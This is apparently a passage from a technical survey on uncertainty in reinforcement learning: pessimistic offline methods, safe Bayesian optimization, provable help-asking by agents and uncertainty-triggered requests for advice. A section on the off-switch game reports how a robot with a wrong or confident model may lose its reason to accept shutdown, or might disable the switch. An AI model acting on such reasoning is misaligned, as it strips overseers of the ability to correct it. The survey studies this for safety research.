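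Luis and colleagues compared MOPO with their own agent, which penalizes uncertainty about the value. They used 12 standard data sets of simulated robots, on which an expert scores about 100. MOPO's originally reported scores average 49.4, but their reimplementation of it averaged 66.8, so implementation details made a large difference. Their own agent averaged 70.2. CBOP, which also estimates uncertainty about values, had the highest average, 79.3. The top methods did not do better on every data set, though. On one data set of a running robot, the original MOPO scored 73.1 and their agent scored 60.7.

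More recent work has questioned how pessimism should combine several uncertain actions. SAC-N, a method from 2021, trains N value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Suppose exactly one of two doors is open. One network rates the left door at 10 and the right at 0, while another gives the opposite ratings. The lowest estimate for each door is 0, so SAC-N scores every choice at 0, including a coin toss between the doors, even though the coin toss is worth 5 on average whichever network is right.

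Chenreddy and Delage (2026) avoid such impossible worst cases in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ERSAC, looks for the worst case within a set of value combinations that are plausible together. One version uses the convex hull of the networks' outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and gives the coin toss its correct value of 5. Another uses an ellipsoid around the average output, shaped by how the actions' values vary together. The designer can size the ellipsoid to cover any chosen share of the networks.

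The tests used data from policies that ranged from cautious to risk-seeking. The table gives the methods' scores for the smallest data sets, where uncertainty matters most. On each task, 100 is the score of a reference policy.

| Task | Policy that collected the data | SAC-N (lowest estimate per action) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid covering 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 5 | 47 | 58 | 60 |
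| Machine Replacement | 93 | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| CartPole | 90 | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander | 89 | 69 | 74 | 97 |

The ellipsoid did best on all four tasks, by a wide margin on LunarLander. The methods performed much more alike with the largest data sets. On RiverSwim, an ellipsoid that covered every network scored 55 instead of 60, probably because a few extreme networks made the agent too pessimistic. On Machine Replacement and CartPole, every method in the table scored below the policy that had collected the data, so with this little data, copying that policy would have worked better.

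Chenreddy and Delage also built the ellipsoid from an epinet, a small attachment to the main network, which needed much less computation than an ensemble. This version ranked among the top three methods on each of five Atari games. However, the epinet uses only the features in the main network's last layer, so it can miss an unfamiliar door.

### Seeking and avoiding in the same agent

An agent can seek uncertainty when it gathers data and avoid it when it learns from simulations. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), modified DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy in simulations generated by a learned model. They added five small networks that each predict an encoding of the next observation, and used disagreement between them as the measure of uncertainty. The agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where the networks disagree, so it gathers data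 there. It discards simulations with too much disagreement before learning from them.

The filter flags a simulated step if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for steps at that depth. It discards a simulation if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged. Disagreement normally grows as a simulation goes on, so the filter compares steps at the same depth. A single threshold for all depths did worse. The drawback of a relative threshold is that if the model is equally bad in most simulations, the average disagreement is high and the filter removes few of them.

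On a simulated highway, the modified agent earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. The bonus and the filter each helped on their own. However, the measured intensity of its crashes was 3,064, about 25% higher than DreamerV3's 2,449. It also drove 28% farther, so if the measure adds up over a drive, the intensity per metre was about the same. Crashes don't matter in a simulator, but the method doesn't limit what the agent may try while exploring, so a real car trained this way would crash too.

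### Safe exploration

Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the probability of any unacceptable action low, even during training. This is stricter than requiring only that the final policy be safe. A well-studied approach starts from a few actions known to be safe and expands the set step by step, using confidence bounds to certify each addition.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examine the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. It looks for the input x with the highest value of an unknown function f, without ever trying an input where f is below a threshold h. The designer supplies at least one safe input and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change. SafeOpt keeps a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every input. It certifies a new input x′ if some input x that it has already certified satisfies

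ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

For example, the delivery robot might need to find its best speed without ever letting its handling score fall below 2. The score can change by at most 4 points for each metre per second. If the score's lower bound at 1 m/s is 4, the score stays at or above 2 within 0.5 m/s of that speed, so SafeOpt certifies speeds up to 1.5 m/s. If trials at 1.5 m/s then raise the lower bound there to 3, SafeOpt can certify speeds up to 1.75 m/s.

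SafeOpt chooses from the certified inputs that might be the best or whose measurement might allow it to certify more. It tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. It is therefore pessimistic about which inputs it may try, but seeks uncertainty among those it has certified.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) explains the simple proof that SafeOpt never tries an unsafe input if its bounds always contain the true function. Safety therefore depends entirely on the bounds. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides a mean and a standard deviation for every input, and sets the bounds at the mean plus or minus β standard deviations. In theory, β must be at least the function's norm, a measure of how sharply the function varies, plus a term for noise. Many implementations instead set β to 2, 3 or 4.

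The bounds have to hold for all inputs throughout the run, so a β of 2 is less cautious than it may seem. Two standard deviations cover 95% of Gaussian errors, but only for one input at one time. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the theory requires a β above 10. They generated 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. On average, the bounds failed at one or more inputs in 2,727 of them, but this number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The data came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the test covered inputs from −2 to 2, so most of the test range had no data, and that is where a safety certificate matters most.

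They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, with β = 2 and a correct Lipschitz constant. In 2,862 runs (29%), the algorithm tried at least one unsafe input, which a designer relying on the certificate would not have expected.

Using the theoretical β restores the guarantee, but it requires knowing an upper limit on the function's norm. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that setting this limit too high can make the algorithm overly conservative, while setting it too low may lead to unsafe exploration. Bounds that are too wide can stop the algorithm from leaving its starting set. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt and its relatives are safe in practice while their safety depends on such a limit.

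Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this assumption about the norm. Fiedler and colleagues based the certificate only on the Lipschitz constant, which engineers can interpret as a maximum rate of change, and found that the resulting algorithm was safe and often performed better. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a provably safe algorithm that estimates the norm from data. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) replaces the assumption with conformal prediction, which controls the rate of safety violations. A low rate may be acceptable if a violation only makes a robot stall, but not if a single violation destroys the robot.

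The necessary limit, a Lipschitz constant, is awkward to estimate from data because the agent has to collect those data safely first. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it for this reason. The robot's door also shows that the method depends heavily on how distance is measured. If two doors look nearly identical, but one leads to a lobby worth 12 and the other to a stairwell worth −6, the value changes by 18 over a tiny distance. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for this would prevent the robot from certifying a new door from familiar ones, while a smaller constant would let it certify the door to the stairwell.

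### The costs of optimism and pessimism

Optimism is dangerous mainly because some trials are irreversible. As in the previous section, a possible lock and a possible stairwell can have the same average and spread, so an optimistic planner gives both doors the same score. Exploration bonuses such as DEVOTE's have the same problem, since they reward an unfamiliar situation whether or not the agent could leave it.

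Pessimism can stop learning, because a robot that avoids an uncertain door never gets the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Pessimism can also leave the robot with no acceptable option. If the corridor is closed and two new doors each have a mean of 7 and a spread of 7.1, subtracting two spreads from the mean gives each door a score of −7.2. A robot that requires a score of at least 0 can use neither. Standing still is a reasonable fallback for a delivery robot, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A pessimistic agent can also hand the decision to a mentor, if one is available.

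The designer also has to choose the multiplier. In the example with five networks, the robot takes the corridor if it subtracts more than about 0.28 spreads and goes through the door if it subtracts less. For an exploring agent, the designer can often try several settings in a simulator, where a poor one only wastes time. For an agent that learns from fixed data, the designer can't test settings this way without running each candidate policy in the real environment. With SafeOpt, the designer can't tune β by trial at all, because only an accident would show that it was too small.

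No single multiplier would be right for every situation, even if the uncertainty were perfectly calibrated. With ten deliveries left, the door in the previous section needed a bonus of 18 if the risk was a lock and a penalty of 9 if it was a stairwell. The door's spread was 5, so the multipliers were +3.6 and −1.8. With 100 deliveries left, they would be about +40 and −20.

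## What can be proved about asking for help

A planner given only the mean and spread of a value estimate can't distinguish a lock from a stairwell, but a porter can. We therefore need to know how often a robot would have to ask for help and what guarantees asking would provide.

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus the total the learner earned. In a typical theorem, the average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. The learner achieves this by trying every option often enough to find the good ones. The proofs therefore assume that it can recover from anything it tries, for example because the environment resets after each episode or because the learner can reach every state from every other.

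### A trap with two actions

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which no such recovery is possible. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment is the same with the two actions swapped.

Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it chooses a with probability p, its expected loss is about (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so no algorithm can make the average regret go to zero in both. The agent needs prior knowledge or someone to ask, and neither more computing power nor a better uncertainty estimate can replace them.

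Some researchers avoid the problem by redefining regret to compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has entered a trap then counts as successful, because every action there is equally good. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter.

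### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a precise framework, KWIK, for learners that admit ignorance. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary chooses each input. The learner must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound, whatever inputs the adversary chooses.

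When H is finite and there is no noise, a simple algorithm meets these conditions. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If they all agree on the new input, it outputs their answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and then discards the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most |H| − 1 of them.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out if the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six hypotheses about who has which role. Suppose Ann and Bob come in together. The hypotheses disagree about whether there will be a fight, so the learner says "I don't know", and then sees one. Cat must be the peacemaker, and the instigator is either Ann or Bob. If Ann and Cat come in the next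 night, the learner can correctly predict peace without knowing who the instigator is. If Ann comes alone, it has to say "I don't know" again. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 hypotheses, so the learner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

Another example in this framework shows how relying on one best guess can go wrong. An agent repeatedly crosses a network of paths, where each edge's cost is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. The agent first takes the middle path, which costs 13. A natural fit to that data predicts 14 for each of the other two paths, so the agent stays on the middle one forever, although the top path costs only 12. A KWIK learner instead checks whether the data determine each edge's cost. One edge's features are the difference between those of two observed edges that cost 3 and 1, so it must cost 2. An edge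 on the top path has features that no combination of the observed edges can produce, so the learner treats its cost as unknown and can try the path.

KWIK learning is impractical for many richer classes of hypotheses. Suppose exactly one of a million doors leads to a stairwell, and the robot doesn't know which. It can't promise that any untried door is safe until it has found the stairwell or ruled out all the other doors, so it may have to ask 999,999 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, use an example of this form and show that allowing even a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often the learner has to ask. If it may make one mistake, it never has to ask more than about √(2|H|) times for any finite class H, which is about 1,400 times for a million hypotheses. In the door example it doesn't have to ask at all, because it can call every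 door safe until it is wrong once. Allowing one mistake is reasonable if it means a wasted trip, but not if it means falling down the stairs.

The problem is worse for a large neural network than for the robot with a million doors. One setting of the network's weights fits all the past data and predicts a lobby behind the new door, while another fits the same data and predicts a stairwell. A learner that kept every setting that fits the data would output "I don't know" at every new door. An ensemble of five networks avoids this only because it leaves out almost all of those settings.

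The guarantee also fails if the true hypothesis is not in H, since all the remaining hypotheses can then give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed the learner's objective to the product of its payoffs. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T rounds.

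Low average regret does not ensure that this product, the chance of surviving every round, is high. Suppose an agent adds a risk of 1/√T in each round. The added risk per round falls as T grows, from 1% over 10,000 rounds to 0.1% over a million. But the chance of surviving all the rounds is about e^(−√T), which is e^(−100) in the shorter run and e^(−1,000) in the longer one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of surviving every round to go to zero. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

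The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. To apply an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x and takes the mentor's action from situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be with the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

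Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem can't be solved in general. If the share of situations in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Their proof divides a line of possible situations into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in the next.

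With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11), or less than 1 in 50,000. The agent would be safe here if it asked one question per section, which is only 10,000 questions in a million rounds, but in the proof, the number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions.

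### When a few questions are enough

The impossible case requires a mentor whose behaviour has no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of two actions. If it is finite, the result holds as long as the environment can't concentrate too much probability on a few situations.
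- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force even the best learner to make. If it is finite, the result holds for any sequence of situations.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that got the answer wrong. It uses these weights to propose an action. The second checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation. If the mentor hasn't, the algorithm asks for help.

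Random questions keep the number of wrong proposals low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Suppose the robot proposes going through a door, and the porter has approved going through another door at a distance of 0.3. If L is 0.01, the proposal adds at most 0.003 to the risk of catastrophe. As T grows, the algorithm requires closer matches, and both the total added risk and the rate of questions go to zero.

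The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to environments where actions have lasting effects, the agent gets only one run, and it may never see the same state twice. The agent must now earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Regret compares its reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap still accumulates regret even if it acts as well as possible from there.

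The proof splits the regret into the part that comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the part that comes from ending up in worse states. If an algorithm's total added risk is at most r for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions, the total regret is at most (T + 1)r. Since r goes to zero, so does the average regret per step. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states.

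How quickly the guarantee becomes useful depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds on average regret and on the rate of questions both fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving them takes 64 times as many steps if n is 2, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a robot that compares raw images. The paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use.

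### What the mentor and the distance have to provide

The mentor in these theorems doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent only has to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the porter sends one robot in a hundred down the stairs, a robot that learns from the porter can do the same without violating the guarantee. However, the porter must follow a fixed policy and answer every request for help before the robot acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

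Similarity is the harder assumption to satisfy. The later paper gives the example of an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, encoding size as a plain number would break the assumption, and a better encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, but it needs an accurate distance to the nearest relevant example. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

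As with SafeOpt, the guarantee depends heavily on how distance is measured. Two CoinRun screens that differ only in the coin's position can be close by an ordinary measure, even though the mentor would act differently in each.

An agent without a mentor may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either abstain, which always yields 0, or follow an existing policy, which yields at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy's expected reward is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most L per unit of distance. They prove that committing in the first round without regard to familiarity can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that if every situation is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can make its average regret go to zero, because any test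 might be ruinous and the agent learns nothing by abstaining. For any fixed distribution of situations, however, their algorithm's average regret does go to zero. It explores only in a trusted region that grows with the planned number of rounds.

### A pessimist that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a different kind of safety guarantee, using a probability for every possible environment, which the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues don't need. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models that includes the true one, and updates each model's probability by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

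To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help when this value exceeds the best worst-case value among its own policies by more than a random margin. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the agent's best worst-case value is 0.4, and the mentor would get 0.7 in the sampled world. If the margin is 0.1, the agent lets the mentor decide. It also asks whenever every available policy has a worst-case value of 0.

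Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor for help goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if the designers can't define that event.

The proof uses a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model fits any data as well as the true model does. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks. If the robot has never gone through a fire door, it won't go through one until the porter has led the way and the rewards have continued.

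The required pessimism can be extreme. Let w be the initial probability of the true model, and c the probability of the doomsday model relative to it. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w, the agent's probability for the true model. If w reaches 0.5, β can be as low as 0.99995.

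This guarantee restricts good events as much as bad ones, since the first use of a harmless shortcut is also unprecedented. It also covers only events that the agent's history and next action determine, so it would not cover a fall if builders had removed the floor behind a familiar door last night. Exact calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

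### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy gets finite bounds by assuming much more about the environment. It has finitely many states, and there are N hypotheses, each describing both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability ε.

The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks the other remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates the step to the advisor. For example, if a robot delegates a step to a porter and the porter goes through a door, this rules out every hypothesis in which the porter never does so, and the robot can use the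 door by itself from then on.

The advisor only has to be safe and occasionally right, so the agent can learn to do much better than the advisor. In a problem with no traps, even an advisor who acts at random is sane. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent matches its mentor, which is a weaker result.

Kosoy's bounds depend on 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. The bound on delegations grows as the fourth root of this horizon, so increasing the horizon from 10,000 steps to 160,000 only doubles that bound, while the bound on average regret per step halves. The bound on delegations grows faster with the number of hypotheses, N, and a hundred times as many hypotheses multiply it by about 1,000. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and then walking into a trap.

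### None of the four rules uses value variance

| Algorithm | When the agent asks | Assumptions about the mentor | Assumptions about the world | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK enumeration, Li and colleagues | Remaining hypotheses disagree about the answer | Gives the true answer | Truth is in a known finite set | No wrong answers, and a limited number of questions |
| Plaut and colleagues | No similar situation in which the mentor chose this action, plus random questions | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Mentor's actions carry over to similar states | Average shortfall from the mentor and rate of questions go to zero |
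| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | Policy is in a countable set | Truth is in a countable set | At least the mentor's value eventually, and probably no unprecedented events |
| Kosoy | A remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never do this | Avoids traps and is sometimes right | Truth is in a finite set, with finitely many states | Close to the best possible reward, with few delegations |

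Plaut and colleagues' agents ask for help mainly when a situation is novel. KWIK enumeration and Kosoy's algorithm use differences among hypotheses, but Kosoy's hypotheses differ about what the advisor would do, not how much an action is worth. Cohen and Hutter's rule comes closest to using value uncertainty, since it compares a value under one plausible model with the worst value under many. Variance would be a poor substitute for that worst case because it almost vanishes when an outcome is very improbable, as in the hallway with ten lamps.

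An ensemble's spread resembles the disagreement in these theorems, but their guarantees don't apply to it. When KWIK hypotheses all agree, the answer must be right because one of them is true, whereas the members of an ensemble can all make the same error.

### The off switch

All of these algorithms ask for help because their rules require it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that is free to avoid supervision would have a reason to accept it. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximize value for the person but doesn't know U.

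If the person always chooses correctly, the benefit of waiting is the value of information for a single choice, as defined earlier, where U is the difference in value between acting and switching off. This benefit is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Suppose Plaut's coffee robot is considering an arm movement that would break a vase. The movement is worth 10 if the owner doesn't care about the vase and −20 if the owner does. If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner cares, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8. At 1%, the values are 9.7 and 9.9, so the benefit of waiting shrinks from 4 to 0.2. If the robot is certain that the owner doesn't care, waiting has no benefit.

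People make mistakes, which can outweigh a small benefit from waiting. If the owner always stops a harmful movement but also stops 5% of the harmless ones, waiting is worth about 9.4 in the 1% case, and the robot does better by going ahead. With this owner, it waits only if it thinks the chance that the vase matters is at least about 2.4%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

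Here the variance of a value finally appears in a theorem. If the robot's beliefs about U are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

More uncertainty raises the first term for a given responsiveness, and a less reliable person lowers it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some supervision would be harmful. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Although an overconfident robot is hard to correct, they also warn against deliberately making a robot less confident than the evidence justifies, because that makes it ineffective.

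### If the robot's model is wrong

The main objection is that the incentive depends on the same beliefs that the off switch is supposed to protect against. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the space of possible rewards removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. If every reward function the robot considers gives the vase no value, the robot can't treat the owner's shout of "stop" as evidence that the vase matters. It has to explain the shout in some other way, for example as a mistake by the owner.

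Learning can also remove the incentive without any error in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game makes the person's decision the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are imperfect, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders. This supports less obedience if the robot's model is good, but a robot with a bad model would also conclude that it should obey less.

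*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold. These include the agent being able to shut itself down, the person never asking for a shutdown when it isn't needed, and the agent knowing what the person has observed. The conditions are demanding, but designers can at least check a proposed system against them.

Carey prefers a shutdown command that works as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the robot's prior and reward model are wrong. Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways of building this into a robot that learns values. Another proposal, which *The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano, is to reward deference directly in training and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown, so that deference doesn't have to come from the robot's uncertainty.

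A fixed rule for asking, like the similarity check of Plaut and colleagues, has some of the same advantage. A robot that is certain the vase is worthless would still stop if its owner had never approved that arm movement in a similar situation. This works only if the distance measure treats a counter with a vase as different from one without, and the robot can't change the rule.

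## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

The algorithms with proofs need a finite list of hypotheses or a reliable measure of similarity, and working systems rarely have either. Most working systems calculate a single number for uncertainty and ask for help when it passes a threshold. Usually they ask for an action, as when the robot asks the porter which way to go. A few instead ask for a fact, such as whether the door is locked, and the robot can use the answer for the rest of the day.

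### Asking when value heads disagree

In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) let a learning agent ask a demonstrator what to do. The agent's network has several output heads that each estimate Q-values, as in bootstrapped DQN. The agent computes the variance across heads for each action, then averages these variances over all actions. If the average is above a threshold, the agent asks the demonstrator and takes the suggested action. Otherwise it explores as usual.

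In the first test, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 1 while avoiding holes worth −1. It had five heads, a threshold of 0.11 and a budget of 700 steps of advice. It learned faster than agents that got no advice or got it at random moments, and it stopped asking before it had used all 700 steps. It did about as well as an agent with "importance advising", where the demonstrator steps in when its values for the best and worst actions differ most. But importance advising requires a demonstrator that has Q-values and watches the agent all the time. In the video game Pong, the agent that asked when its heads disagreed did better than all the others and used less advice.

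These tests measured how fast an agent learns. An agent that fails to ask in them only learns more slowly, so the results don't show whether it is safe not to ask when disagreement is low.

The researchers set the threshold by hand for each task. A variance of 0.11 is a standard deviation of 0.33, or a third of the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the variances would rise a hundredfold, and an agent with the same threshold would ask almost everywhere.

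Averaging the variance over actions causes another problem. The delivery robot's five estimates for the new door have a variance of 50. If the only other action is a familiar corridor with no variance, the average is 25. If there are nine such familiar alternatives, the average is 5, although the robot knows just as little about the door.

A small ensemble can also make the uncertainty measure too coarse to tune. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the method again on balancing a pole on a cart, a task with two actions. The uncertainty depended on how many of the five heads disagreed with the majority, so it could only be 0, 0.2 or 0.3. A designer could make the agent ask either at any disagreement or only when two heads disagreed with the rest. The agent did well at first, while it was getting continuous advice, but its performance then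 fell because the threshold made it use its advice budget badly. Performance began to recover only around episode 500.

### Asking when the return varies

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used return variance as the trigger. Their agent, HULA, learns without any help and asks an expert only after training. It needs the average of the squared return, M, as well as the average return, Q. The return is G = r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step on. Squaring this and averaging gives a recursion like the Bellman equation:

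M = r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′

variance = M − Q²

Suppose the robot is one step away from the door whose lock tosses a coin on contact. The step costs 1 and the discount is 0.9. At the door, the return is 10 or 0, so Q is 5 and M is 50. One step earlier, Q is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 and M is 1 − 9 + 40.5 = 32.5, so the variance is 32.5 − 12.25 = 20.25. This equals the door's variance of 25 times 0.9², as it should. The equation printed in the paper omits r from the middle term, which would give a variance of 38.25.

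HULA responds to different doors than Da Silva and colleagues' agent does. Of the three doors compared earlier, that agent's value heads should disagree only at the fixed door that the robot has never tried. HULA has no data on that door, so its estimate there is just a guess. HULA would ask at the door that a caretaker resets before each run, where a question is useful, but also at the coin-toss lock, where the porter can't help.

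The experiments avoided the coin-toss problem by making the expert unusually powerful. On two of the three maps, the floor was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The expert's actions always worked, so calling the expert removed the randomness, which a porter on a slippery floor could not do. The third map was more realistic. The agent saw only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it, and some places looked identical, so the expert had information that the agent lacked.

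Singi and colleagues compared HULA with agents that could call the expert as an extra action and were penalized for each call during training. Each of these agents made about 70,000 calls while learning on the slippery maps, and HULA made none. On a map with traps, both approaches did about equally well for the same number of calls after training. On the map with identical-looking places, HULA did better with budgets of two to eight calls.

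HULA did worse on a map with a risky shortcut. The agents that had trained with the expert headed for the shortcut, because their values included the help they would get there. HULA's values were calculated as if it would always be alone, so it went around. An agent that considers asking only once it is already uncertain can miss plans that become good when help is available.

### How sensitive the threshold is

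Singi and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted performance against the number of calls, which shows the whole trade-off. But a deployed robot has to use one threshold, and its designer usually has to choose it before knowing what will change.

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) tested ways to decide when a robot that learns by copying an expert should ask for a correction. In DAgger methods, the robot acts, the expert corrects some of its actions, and the robot retrains on the corrections. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for a correction when several copies of its policy disagree and a separate classifier predicts that the expert would act differently. With the new method, ConformalDAgger, the robot keeps an uncertainty interval around its own action and asks when the interval grows too wide.

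The robot adjusts the interval as it works. Suppose the interval should contain the expert's action 90% of the time and the adjustment step is 1 cm. The interval's limit moves out by 0.9 cm whenever the expert's action falls outside it and in by 0.1 cm whenever the action falls inside, so the limit stays about the same on average when one action in ten falls outside. In the basic rule, the robot also divides each change by the probability of receiving feedback at that moment, so feedback that was unlikely to arrive moves the limit further. The coverage guarantee applies to the long run, but Zhao and colleagues note that real deployments are short.

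In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a new goal in the fifth round of practice. Before the switch, the expert gave feedback on about 20% of steps, mostly without being asked. In the round with the switch, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The ensemble members had all learned the old goal, so their predictions were unlikely to differ much. When the researchers changed the arm's starting position instead, the two methods did about equally well.

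The sensitivity test varied the threshold for both methods:

| Threshold | EnsembleDAgger | ConformalDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Noticed the switch, but asked on 70–80% of steps even in the first round | Noticed the switch, but asked on 70–80% of steps even in the first round |
| 0.09 | Missed the switch and kept making wrong predictions | Adapted to the new goal |
| 0.18 or more | Not tested | Might not ask, and had to rely on unrequested corrections |

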